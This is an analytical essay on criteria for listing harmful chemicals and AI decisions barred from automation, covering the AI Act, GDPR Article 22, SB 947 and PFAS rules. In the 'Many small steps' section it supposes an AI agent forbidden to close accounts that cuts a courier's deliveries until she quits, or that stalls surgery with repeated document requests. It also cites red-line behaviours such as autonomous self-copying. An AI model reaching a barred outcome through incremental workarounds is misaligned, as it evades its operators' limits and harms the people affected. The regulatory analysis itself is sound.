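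The chair suggested adopting the profile while collecting more information, and fifteen members supported this. The treaty allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort, and the committee had voted before, on the pesticide endosulfan. But Xiao opposed any vote, and the committee postponed the decision for a year. The revised profile was on the agenda for September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

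Published accounts of the disagreement differ. The BRS Secretariat (2025), which serves the Stockholm treaty and two related ones, announced that the experts agreed all the criteria were met and lacked consensus only on global action. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that members failed to agree on two of the criteria, long-range transport and harm to human health. It also reported that the chair confirmed that harm to either people or the environment is enough to meet the treaty's harm requirement. Doubts about human cancer therefore need not have stopped the profile.

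This argument was about how sure the committee had to be and who had to convince whom, so none of the numerical thresholds could have settled it. Under the treaty, the committee is not to wait for full certainty, but the text does not specify how much certainty is enough. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that on the last day experts were asking one another how many studies a risk profile needs to cite to count as conclusive.

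A criterion such as "causes serious harm" is incomplete until its drafters decide whether the regulator must prove harm or the company must prove safety. The choice matters because the regulator will probably have little data. Suppose it wants to add the closing of couriers' accounts to the list and has forty complaints but no figures on wrongful closures, because only the platforms hold them. If the regulator must prove harm, a platform can keep the decision off the list by publishing nothing, whereas a platform that must prove its software is safe has a reason to release its records.

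Read-across, which means inferring the risks of one case from evidence about a similar one, could also help. The European Commission describes incidents in which an algorithm wrongly flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud, leading to needless investigations. A regulator might infer something about fraud scores for couriers from these incidents, since both kinds of system look for suspicious patterns in the records of people who depend on the outcome. This inference would be weaker than the one between brominated and chlorinated dioxins, which an Austrian observer could support by pointing out that both bind to the same receptor in the body.

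### Listing by hazard and listing by risk

A caustic drain cleaner can burn skin anywhere, but it is more likely to burn someone under a kitchen sink than inside a sealed production line. Its capacity to burn is a hazard, and the harm expected from its actual use is a risk. Under *hazard-based listing*, a regulator restricts something because of the harm it is inherently capable of causing. Under *risk-based listing*, the regulator also considers who will come into contact with it, how often and with what protection. The Stockholm procedure starts with a chemical's properties, which is close to hazard-based listing, and then moves towards risk-based listing.

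In the EU, the Commission can restrict certain carcinogens and similar substances in consumer products without a full dossier. One proposal for revising REACH would extend this shortcut to more classes of hazard. *Action 4*, a paper by Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, opposes the extension and argues for *targeted restrictions*, each with its own assessment of risks, costs and alternatives.

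Cefic's best example is nitrous oxide, the gas in whipped-cream cans. The EU classified it as toxic for reproduction, which meant that under REACH companies could no longer supply it to the public, although EU food law approves it as an additive. In December 2024, officials were discussing an exemption to fix this. The paper also cites a consultancy's estimate that extending the shortcut could affect as many as 12,000 substances and leave the industry with a net loss of around 12% of its product portfolio by 2040, even after substitution and exemptions. Companies that would bear those losses supplied some of the information, so the figures deserve some caution, but the nitrous oxide example does not depend on them.

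The main argument against going case by case is that it takes too long. The EU needed about five years, from 2021 to 2026, to turn the proposal on the explosives ingredient 2,4-DNT into an entry. Even if officials could finish a hundred such files a year, the 12,000 substances Cefic cites would take 120 years, so its figure also counts against the case-by-case approach. People remain exposed in the meantime, and a manufacturer can switch to a chemical relative that nobody has assessed. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, made a similar complaint about the brominated dioxins, whose chlorinated relatives governments had already agreed to control.

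Both arguments carry over to barred decisions. The hazard of a decision is the harm a wrong one can do to the person concerned, while the risk also depends on how often the software is wrong and how many people it is used on. The EU's platform directive is hazard-based, since a person has to decide to close an account however accurate the software is. This creates a version of the whipped-cream problem, because a platform needs a human to suspend the account of a driver whose licence expires at midnight, even though the only fact in question is a date.

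Risk-based listing would avoid that result, but it suits software less well than chemicals. Benzene has the same properties every year, so a good study of it stays useful. A platform may update its fraud software every few weeks, and a regulator can learn little about one platform's error rate from another's. By the time a regulator had assessed the software's risk, that version might no longer be in use. Listing by hazard therefore seems easier to justify for decisions than for chemicals, provided that somebody narrows the entries that cover harmless cases.

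### Article 7 of the AI Act and its comparative test

The AI Act's most detailed criteria are for a list of high-risk uses, Annex III, rather than a list of bans. A company may use AI for a purpose in Annex III if it meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to the annex only if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment, education or essential services. The use must also pose a risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already listed.

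The article names factors for the Commission to consider in making this comparison. Several would suit a list of barred decisions:

- how far the system acts on its own, and whether a person can override it
- how severe the harm could be, and how many people it could affect
- how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out
- whether the people affected are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system
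- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are
- whether existing law already provides redress or prevents the harm

Article 7 does not weight these factors. The European Commission considers that it has some discretion in applying them, as long as it duly takes them into account. It also interprets the threshold as requiring a demonstrable risk, so novelty or public concern alone is not enough.

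For example, the Commission judged cameras that detect traffic offences less risky than the police uses already on the list, although they fall under law enforcement, one of the eight areas. Its main reason was that a traffic offence is typically an administrative matter, with milder consequences than a crime. One member state suggested adding AI that helps authorities grant driving, firearms and explosives permits. The Commission found little evidence to justify this and left the matter for monitoring.

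### What a comparative test inherits

Comparing a new use with those already on the list is easier than giving it an absolute score. For example, officials can judge whether a firearms permit matters as much as a school place without having to score either. The comparison also limits what they can add without going back to the legislature. However, if the existing list is poorly chosen, comparisons with it will be unreliable.

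Article 7 does not specify which listed use a new one should be compared with, and the Commission's word "equivalent" does not settle the question. Suppose a regulator could score harm from 0 to 10, and the uses already on a list scored 4, 6 and 9. A new use that scored 5 would qualify if compared with the mildest entry but not if compared with the average. If the mildest entry is the standard, one mild use listed through a political bargain makes it easier for every later candidate to qualify. If the average is the standard, the regulator would have to reject a use more harmful than one it already regulates.

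The test will also repeat any mistakes legislators made in the first version of Annex III, such as overrating some risks and missing others, even though its results will look consistent. That version came out of legislative negotiation, and no public document explains how the legislators applied the factors to each use in it.

Uses that cause unfamiliar kinds of harm are also harder to add to the list. Chatbots that offer therapy-like support, for example, affect people's mental health through long private conversations, unlike systems that score loan applications. The European Commission found that most of these chatbots do not fit any use currently in Annex III. The Commission cannot by itself add a use that falls outside the annex's eight areas, however harmful, and it does not have to review those areas until August 2028. New uses have also had less time to cause incidents that would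 show their harm.

The Stockholm criteria avoid this because their thresholds don't depend on what is already on the list. A chemical with a half-life of seven months in soil exceeds the six-month threshold however many chemicals the treaty covers. The committee compared brominated dioxins with chlorinated ones to estimate how toxic the brominated ones were, but it never had to decide whether they were as bad as DDT. A list of barred decisions could also use a fixed test, such as whether a wrong decision can deprive someone of a home, a livelihood or necessary treatment. Regulators could then use earlier entries as evidence of how such decisions go wrong.

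### The conditions for a ban under Article 5

The AI Act gives no criteria for listing a practice in Article 5, its list of banned practices, so the European Commission has inferred them from the law's purpose. It will consider a change only if at least two conditions hold: a new or emerging practice undermines EU values or rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU law leaves a gap. The Commission can only propose a ban, because changing Article 5 requires new legislation.

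The second condition often decides whether a practice is banned. When one member state suggested banning AI intended for developing or spreading malware, the Commission answered that existing EU laws seemed to cover the risks sufficiently. In its 2026 review, however, the Commission flagged a potential gap for AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented. It concluded that the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not apply, because the software does not manipulate the victims into doing anything.

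The gap condition keeps a list short, and it would be useful for lists of barred decisions. Someone who proposed an EU entry on automated refusals of medical cover would have to show what data protection law's existing limits on solely automated decisions leave open. But an existing law may fail to stop a practice it covers if regulators rarely enforce it, and a reviewer who reads only the statutes will miss that gap.

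The first condition is much looser. Almost any decision that harms someone touches a Charter right, since the Charter includes privacy, property, non-discrimination and protection against unjustified dismissal. The Commission narrows the condition by looking for practices that are "particularly harmful and abusive", a phrase from the Act's preamble, but the phrase gives little guidance on how to decide which practices qualify. The condition is also closer to a test of hazard than of risk, because the Commission describes the banned practices as violating rights "by their inherent nature", so a low error rate would not make them acceptable.

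### How far the Act is based on risk

The EU presents the AI Act as risk-based, with stricter rules for higher risks. Some legal scholars object that parts of it are not truly risk-based. They argue that a risk-based law should weigh a system's harms against its benefits and base its categories on evidence. In their account, the Commission relied heavily on public consultation and acknowledged that data on harm from AI were scarce. The Council and the Parliament later added practices and areas to the Act's lists with little explanation. Article 7 does require the Commission to consider benefits when it wants to add a high-risk use, but only as one factor among many.

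The same critics object to the fixed categories. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector it is used in, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for an exception, while the Act does not cover military systems.

The complaint about evidence is persuasive, and it also applies to the laws on barred decisions, since a legislature can ban automated dismissal without any estimate of how many dismissals software gets wrong. The complaint about fixed categories is weaker. Any list sorts cases in advance, so it treats some harmless ones as dangerous. People accept this because the alternative is to assess every system separately, which is slow and leaves companies unsure of their position until then. The complaint is a reason to draw the categories carefully and to provide a way to exempt harmless cases.

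These scholars also object, more fundamentally, that risks come in degrees and regulators can trade them off, but in law a fundamental right either has been breached or has not. They argue that ranking violations from mild to severe, as Article 7 seems to require, therefore rests on a misunderstanding of what rights are. Yet a drafter with room for ten entries has to put some violations before others. Courts already do something similar when they award one victim more compensation than another, without implying that the smaller wrong was acceptable.

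### Red lines

In the international debate, a *red line* for AI is a limit that no developer or user should cross anywhere. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes that a good red line should be clear enough for people to define and measure a violation. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, and it should apply in the same way across contexts, places and times.

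The paper distinguishes unacceptable uses, which people must not make of AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must not engage in even when a user asks. The candidate behaviours include copying itself autonomously, breaking into computers, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and attacking people. The paper acknowledges that several candidates fail its own test. Whether advice on weapons counts as effective depends on what the user already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. The ban on attacking people has a possible exception for authorised military use, which weakens the case for calling it universal.

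They also want a red line to be hard to comply with, requiring much more than a simple output filter, so that it pushes companies towards better safety engineering. This is an odd criterion for a list, because how hard a rule is to follow has no bearing on how bad the conduct is. A harmful practice would be a poor candidate just because a company could easily stop it.

Few barred decisions would meet the three main criteria. Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision probably would, but dismissing an employee would not. Employment law varies between countries, and many people would not find an automated dismissal obviously unacceptable if it were accurate and open to appeal. The criteria suit a treaty, which needs agreement from governments with very different laws. A national legislature that adopted them would list very few decisions.

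In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, governments still had no such agreement, even on autonomous weapons, one of the most obvious candidates.

### Three decisions compared

The table compares three decisions that a company might want to automate: refusing to cover a patient's surgery, dismissing an employee, and refusing a refund on a €15 purchase. Four of the five criteria are close to factors in Article 7, and the fifth is the practical matter of who could decide instead. The volumes and working times are assumptions for one large insurer, one large employer and one large online shop.

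| Criterion | Refusing surgery cover | Dismissing an employee | Refusing a €15 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a mistake | Pain, disability or death | Loss of income, perhaps of a home or career | €15 |
| Reversibility | Good if the correction comes before the patient gets worse | Partial: the job may come back, but not the lost months | Complete |
| Scale | 10,000 decisions a year | 1,000 a year | 10 million a year |
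| Contestability | A doctor can supply evidence, but the patient may be too ill to appeal | A tribunal may hear the case, often after months | Complaining is easy but rarely worth the time |
| Human alternative | Doctors, at 30 minutes a case: 5,000 hours a year | Managers, at two hours a case: 2,000 hours a year | Staff, at five minutes a case: about 833,000 hours a year |

Most people would rank the refund last. It is the least severe and the easiest to reverse, and having humans decide every case would take roughly 490 full-time staff. To do the same, the insurer would need about three doctors, and the employer would need little more than one manager working full-time for a year.

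Refunds take priority over dismissals if the drafter adds up the losses of everyone affected. Suppose the software makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases, so that a shop wrongly keeps €15 from each of 100,000 customers and an employer wrongly dismisses ten people. The customers lose €1.5 million in total. If each dismissed worker loses €30,000 in wages before finding other work, the workers lose €300,000, a fifth as much.

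That conclusion seems wrong, but more data would not show why. It is wrong only if a large loss to one person matters more than many small losses that add up to more. Many people believe this, partly because a customer can absorb the loss of €15, while a dismissed worker may be unable to pay the rent. A drafter can build this belief into the criteria by counting only losses above a certain size, or by giving severity much more weight than scale. Either choice is a value judgment, though the result may look like a calculation.

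Dismissal and refusing surgery cover are harder to rank. If drafters rank decisions by the worst possible outcome, refusing surgery cover comes first, because a patient can die. If they rank by how hard a mistake is to undo, dismissal might come first, at least when the surgery is a hip replacement that can wait and the insurer answers appeals within a week. For an urgent cancer operation, refusing cover comes first on both criteria. "Refusing surgery cover" may therefore be too broad to rank.

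Article 7's treatment of reversibility includes a value judgment. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, whatever technical means exist to correct it. The refused hip replacement would therefore count as hard to reverse even if the insurer paid a week later. An unjustified dismissal probably would too, since it affects a Charter right. This rule protects people from a company that cites an appeals process nobody uses as proof that its decisions are reversible, but it also means that reversibility cannot distinguish the refused operation from the dismissal.

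How the criteria are combined matters as much as which criteria are used. The Commission weighs the Article 7 factors together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In principle, refund decisions could be listed because there are so many of them, even though each is trivial. The Stockholm committee sets a separate threshold for each of its four properties, so a harmless chemical stays off the list however persistent it is. For barred decisions, a severity threshold seems better because it keeps trivial decisions off the list whatever their volume and forces the drafters to state openly how much harm to one person is enough.

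Drafters who use a monetary limit still have to choose the amount. A limit of €500 would keep a €15 refund off the list and put most dismissals on it. It would also keep off a €200 refund to a customer who needed the money for food that month. If the limit depended on what each customer could afford, a shop would have to find out the customer's income before it knew whether its software was allowed to decide.

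## How an entry is worded: what is barred and how much autonomy is too much

An entry on a list of barred decisions must specify which decision it covers, which people or settings it applies to, and how much automation triggers it. "AI may not fire people" specifies none of these. It leaves open whether suspending a courier without pay counts as firing her, whether a platform can "fire" someone who is officially self-employed, and whether the ban still applies once a manager has glanced at the software's recommendation. Three enacted laws differ on these points.

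| Law | Decision | People | Automation that triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform work directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or closing an account, or doing equivalent harm | People who work through a platform | Any such decision that a human did not take |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Anyone whose personal data an organisation processes | A decision based "solely" on automated processing |
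| California's SB 947 | Discipline and termination | Employees | Relying "solely" on a system is forbidden; relying on it "primarily" requires human corroboration |

A case must satisfy all three parts of an entry, so one narrow part can limit the entry even when the other two are broad. Article 22 applies to almost every organisation in the EU and to almost any serious decision, but a company may be able to avoid it by adding a person to the process.

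### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a prohibition in principle, which binds a company whether or not anyone invokes it, although the wording sounds like a right someone has to claim. A right of that kind would be of little use to a courier who does not know that software closed her account.

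The legislators did not define "a decision" in the GDPR. The Court gave the word a broad meaning, partly because, under the preamble, a decision "may include a measure". Lowering a courier's priority for new deliveries could therefore count as a decision, even if nobody at the platform would call it one.

"Based solely on automated processing" sets how automated a decision must be for the rule to apply. A literal reading would let a company avoid the rule by paying someone to press a button, so regulators read the phrase less literally. According to AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK has put a similar idea into its statute. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing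 and significant decisions* treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This wording is clearer about sham reviewers, but it shifts the room for legal dispute from "solely" to "meaningful".

Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so it can also apply to software that does no profiling, such as a program that only reads the expiry date on a driving licence.

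Finally, the decision must produce "legal effects" or affect the person "similarly significantly". Cancelling a contract, refusing child benefit or turning someone away at a border has a legal effect. The second phrase covers decisions that don't change a person's legal rights. Nobody has a right to a bank loan, for example, but the preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application, along with online recruiting without human intervention. The text sets no explicit minimum for legal effects, so a shop's refusal of a €15 refund it owes under a contract arguably counts, although the usual reading is that Article 22 covers only serious effects.

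The article allows such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. It identifies the decisions only by description, without naming specific ones such as dismissal or eviction.

### When a credit score is the decision

The Court's case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in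 Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. SCHUFA had therefore already made a decision about OQ before the bank acted on the score.

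The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ. The bank would have to explain it if its refusal was automated, but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, a test that almost any computer-generated score would pass. Whether Article 22 covers the score then depends on whether it plays a "determining role" in what the lender does, so a loan officer's signature on the refusal does not exempt it. For scores that one company sells to another, the threshold is now closer to "primarily" than to "solely".

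That seems right on the facts, but it has some awkward results. SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its clients behave. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that always follows it but only as information at a bank that often does not. The Court also gave no figure below "almost all", so it is unclear what would happen if banks refused 70% of applicants with low scores. And its argument about circumvention involved three parties. A platform that scores its own couriers and passes the scores to its own managers holds all the information itself, so the gap that worried the Court would not arise in the same form.

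### How California's wording moved

SB 947's drafters repeatedly changed the degree of reliance that triggers the rule, along with the decisions and people covered.

SB 7, the vetoed 2025 predecessor of SB 947, would at one stage have forbidden employers to rely "primarily" on a system for discipline or dismissal, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 947 banned only sole reliance, but it began with a strict rule on human checks. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, announced that the bill would require independent verification whenever a system was used to "assist" in such a decision. A committee analysis from April shows that the rule still applied when a system was used to "assist", and that a human reviewer had to conduct an independent investigation. By June,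 according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 947, the independent investigation remained but the wording had changed from "assist" to "primarily relies".

The enacted text replaces the investigation with corroboration, and the reviewer may use the same data that produced the result. This may be the most important change. Suppose a broken scanner records forty delivered parcels as missing and the software flags the employee who delivered them as a thief. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find forty parcels recorded as missing and so corroborate the result, even though the employee is innocent. An independent investigation might have included calling a few of the customers.

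Before the governor signed the bill, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advised employers that a manager would need to review every kind of supporting material the bill lists, from personnel files to witness interviews. The text on GovBuddy gives these only as examples of what supporting information "may include", so an employer that followed this advice would be doing more than the law requires.

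The workers covered also changed. The June version protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", the usual word for closing a platform worker's account. Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The enacted version protects employees and covers "disciplinary or termination" decisions. However, the clause that shifts the burden of proof to the employer still refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and a court may have to decide whether "deactivation" still means anything there. A courier classed as self-employed, the kind of worker the EU directive was largely written for, would probably have to show that she is really an employee before SB 947 helps her. The statute's broad definition of "employ", to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", could help her do that.

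The law defines an automated decision system broadly, to include processes derived from statistics or data analytics as well as AI, but it excludes tools such as spam filters, calculators and databases. The definition may be narrow in one respect, because the system must issue "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A language model that writes "dismiss" at the end of a three-page assessment clearly does this. If the model left out that last line, the employer could argue that the output is not simplified, even though any manager would understand what the assessment implies.

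Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that relied primarily on a system must also say so when it tells the employee its decision. But the employer is the first to judge whether its reliance was "primary". If it decides that its reliance was not primary, it sends no notice, and the employee, who has to prove that the system was used, may never learn about it.

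### Testing "solely" and "primarily"

SB 947 defines neither word. A manager who has approved all 500 dismissals that the software recommended may be approving them without checking, or she may be careful and the software very good. Nobody can tell which from her approval rate without knowing how often the software is wrong. If 2% of its recommendations are mistaken and a careful manager would catch every mistake, the chance that she would find nothing to reverse in 500 cases is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. If only 0.1% are mistaken, the chance is about 61%, so a careful manager could easily have the same record.

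In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person reviews the decision before it applies and has discretion to alter it, or simply applies what the system decided. By that test, decisions are solely automated when a manager rubber-stamps the software's output but not when she reviews it carefully, although the records look the same. A rule that covers decisions relying "primarily" on software is easier to use here, because the employer probably relies primarily on it in both cases. Both managers then have to corroborate the output, and a tribunal can ask each of them what she looked at.

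"Primarily" is also ambiguous, because a score can cause a decision without being the reason for it. For example, a high fraud score might prompt a manager to watch doorbell footage, see an employee taking a parcel, and dismiss them. Nobody would have watched the footage without the score, but the footage justifies the dismissal by itself. It would be odd to call this primary reliance on the software, though the description would fit if the manager had only the score and two vague complaints. A drafter could ask whether the other evidence would have justified the decision without the score. A tribunal could answer that more easily than decide whether the score supplied more than half of the manager's reasons.

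Whether an entry applies also depends on the type of decision it covers. In an ICO example, a system automatically calculates a factory worker's pay for each shift from her monitored productivity. The ICO classes this as solely automated decision-making. The system would be automated enough to fall under SB 947's ban, but the ban would not apply because an ordinary pay formula is neither discipline nor termination.

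Neither word works well for software that chooses whom humans look at. Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff has a system that flags 50 for poor performance, and managers study those 50 files closely and dismiss 30 people. A human made every dismissal, but the software alone determined that the other 9,950 would face no scrutiny. If it flags older workers more readily than younger ones who perform equally badly, reviewing each file will not reveal this, since everyone dismissed may have performed badly. A court might extend the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the flag as a decision, but managers dismissed only 30 of the 50 people flagged, which is well short of "almost all".

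### Many small steps

These examples all involve one output about one person, but an AI agent might never produce such an output. Suppose a platform tells its agent to keep unreliable couriers off busy routes but forbids it to close accounts. A courier earns €600 a week. The agent gives her slightly fewer deliveries each week, so she earns 10% less than the week before. After seven weeks she is earning about €287 a week and leaves, although her account is still open. An insurer's agent could similarly keep a patient from having an operation without ever refusing it, by asking for another document each time she sends one.

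The platform directive's phrase about equivalent harm might cover the courier's case, if a court treats the seven adjustments as one decision. An entry that named only account closure would not cover it.

One response is to limit how long an agent may act before it has to involve a person. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes this to reduce the risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe. Laws often use training computation as a sign of danger, but Osogami argues that this misses agents that gain much of their ability from reasoning while they run. An agent's actions are also easier to record than the states of the world that would precede a catastrophe, which are hard to specify, let alone observe. Designers can remove obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a weapon, so that each remaining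 action is harmless by itself under normal conditions, but a sequence of thousands or millions of them might still be dangerous.

Under Osogami's simplest rule, an agent may take T actions in a row before it must consult a human, provided there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would file a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit, how actions count towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They might count only actions with outside effects, such as a call to another company's software, and not the agent's internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

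The number of steps is a poor measure of harm. An agent can close an account in one step, while one that reads a thousand research papers may harm nobody. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk, but replies that longer sequences give an agent more ways to do damage. This is true, but longer sequences also make the evidence hard to collect. With ten permitted actions there are 100,000 possible sequences of five and 10^20 of twenty, so no developer could test them all, and a rule based on a sample may miss the few harmful ones. Developers also choose what counts as an action, which tempts them to bundle fifty calls into one. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

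For barred decisions, measuring the harm would also be more direct than counting the agent's steps. Osogami counts steps because nobody can describe in advance how a catastrophe would unfold, but a legislator can describe the harm a barred decision might do, such as a courier losing her livelihood.

### One substance or ten thousand

Chemical regulators also have to choose between naming substances and describing them. The EU's entry on 2,4-DNT, the explosives ingredient, names one substance. The proposed restriction on PFAS, often called "forever chemicals", would cover more than 10,000. According to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*, they all contain carbon–fluorine bonds, among the strongest in organic chemistry, and do not break down easily in the environment. The proposal defines the group by chemical structure. ChemLinked, a regulatory information service, says this is to prevent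 *regrettable substitution*, in which manufacturers replace a banned chemical with one that proves as harmful.

An entry can also cover a group of intermediate size. Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026) reports that a new EU regulation lists the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, a family of PFAS with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms, as persistent organic pollutants. This entry is easier to justify than a ban on all PFAS because its members are so alike, but a manufacturer can look for a substitute with a shorter chain or a different fluorinated structure.

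The wide group has the opposite problem. The proposal, which Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted in January 2023, includes fluoropolymers, plastics used in industries such as aerospace and semiconductor manufacturing. According to CDX, another regulatory news service, a study for the European Parliament examined six of these plastics and fluorinated gases and found that substitution was often not technically feasible. The study recommended exempting critical sectors without a time limit and leaving the gases out altogether.

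ECHA's two committees divided along similar lines. The Committee for Risk Assessment adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. It found existing rules insufficient and wanted conditions on any exemption, including a PFAS management plan for each site and emissions reports. According to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, this committee favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for specific uses. María Ottati, who chairs the socio-economic committee, said targeted exemptions would keep the measure "proportionate and workable", as quoted in European Rubber Journal's *PFAS committees back EU-wide restrictions, with derogations*.

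In its draft of 10 March, the socio-economic committee also admitted that some sectors had not been evaluated enough to judge whether the restriction or its possible exemptions were proportionate, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). After a consultation that closed in May, the committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, which Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* describes as the end of almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. The Commission still has to draft the legislation, which is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

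Defining the group by structure meant that regulators did not have to prove that each of 10,000 substances is harmful. They still had to study how industries use those substances, but mostly to decide what to exempt rather than what to list. That is probably a good trade when substitutes are easy to invent, because a manufacturer who wants to keep using a chemical then has to explain why. It is a worse one if most members of the group turn out to be harmless or indispensable.

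Barred decisions similarly vary in breadth. SB 947's entry is narrow, Article 22 covers a very large group of decisions but exempts much of it, and the platform directive names a few decisions and adds a general phrase.

### What a decision has in place of a structure

Chemical structure is useful to a drafter because a chemist can establish it from a sample, whatever the manufacturer calls the substance or intends to do with it, and because it predicts what regulators are worried about. The strength of the carbon–fluorine bond, for example, is a large part of why PFAS last so long. A decision has no comparable fixed structure, so a drafter has to find something else that is both checkable and connected to the harm.

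An entry that bars a decision by name is easy to check but also easy to get around. If software may not "terminate" a courier, a platform can let it "pause" her instead, or leave her account open and offer her no work. A chemist can similarly evade a narrow entry on a list of banned drugs by slightly altering the molecule, though that takes a laboratory.

The method used to make a decision is harder to disguise. An entry could cover any decision that rests on a predicted trait such as honesty or reliability, and an inspector could look for such predictions in the software before it harmed anyone. But the method is a poor guide to how much harm a decision can do, because a platform can use the same reliability score to dismiss a courier or to choose who gets a birthday voucher.

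Defining barred decisions by their effect on the person comes closest to defining PFAS by their chemical structure. A courier whose dismissal is given another name still loses the income, and both Article 22 and the platform directive use effects to cover decisions they do not name. The weakness is that the same decision can affect people differently, as with a refund, whereas a PFAS molecule always has the same structure. Effects also become visible late, while a laboratory can test a frying pan before anyone buys it.

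A drafter could reduce these problems by naming the obvious decisions and adding a threshold for measured effects. For example, an entry might require a human to decide before software closes an account, or before automated measures aimed at one courier together cut her platform earnings to less than half their average over the previous three months. This would cover the seven small cuts because it counts their combined effect, and the platform already has the figures it would need to stop its agent in time. The words "aimed at one courier" are meant to exclude a quiet season that affects everyone, and a platform's lawyers would certainly challenge them. The measure works only for earnings, so an entry on medical cover would need a different one, perhaps the number of days a patient has waited for an answer, with a threshold that someone would have to choose.

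## Exemptions: for which uses, for how long and on whose proof

A broad entry on a list covers cases that nobody meant to bar. Under the EU's platform directive, for example, only a human may suspend a driver, even one whose licence has expired. An *exemption*, which EU chemical law calls a derogation, lets a listed use continue, usually for a stated purpose and period.

Whoever drafts an exemption must decide what it is for, when it ends and who must prove the need for it. Suppose a regulator lets platforms use software to suspend drivers with expired licences. If the stated purpose is "safety", a platform could use the exemption for almost any suspension. If the exemption has no end date, there is no set time to check how platforms are using it. And if the regulator must prove that platforms no longer need the exemption, it will need figures that only the platforms hold.

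### Essential uses

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1992 its member governments agreed on a test for uses that could continue after the phase-out. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if people's health or safety depends on it or it is "critical for the functioning of society". The use must also have no available substitute that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

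Asthma inhalers that used CFCs as a propellant met both conditions for years, because patients needed the medicine and manufacturers had no other propellant ready. Hairspray would have failed the first condition even if no other propellant existed.

Only a government, not a company, could nominate a use, and in most cases it had to do so at least nine months before the meeting that would decide on the nomination. An expert panel then advised on the quantity, how long the need would last and how to make substitutes available sooner. Even for an essential use, members were to permit new production only if users had taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and existing stocks could not meet the need. The panel also had to consider which accepted uses should lose their status. Later meetings decided on nominations for a single year, such as 2013, according to the UNEP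 Ozone Secretariat.

The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept* (2024) adapts the test to the most harmful chemicals in the EU, such as carcinogens and hormone disruptors. It keeps both conditions. A substance that provides only convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury should normally fail. The result also depends on the setting, so a substance might pass in a lamp for hospital surgery but fail in a lamp for the home. It makes no difference whether a particular company or customer considers the use essential.

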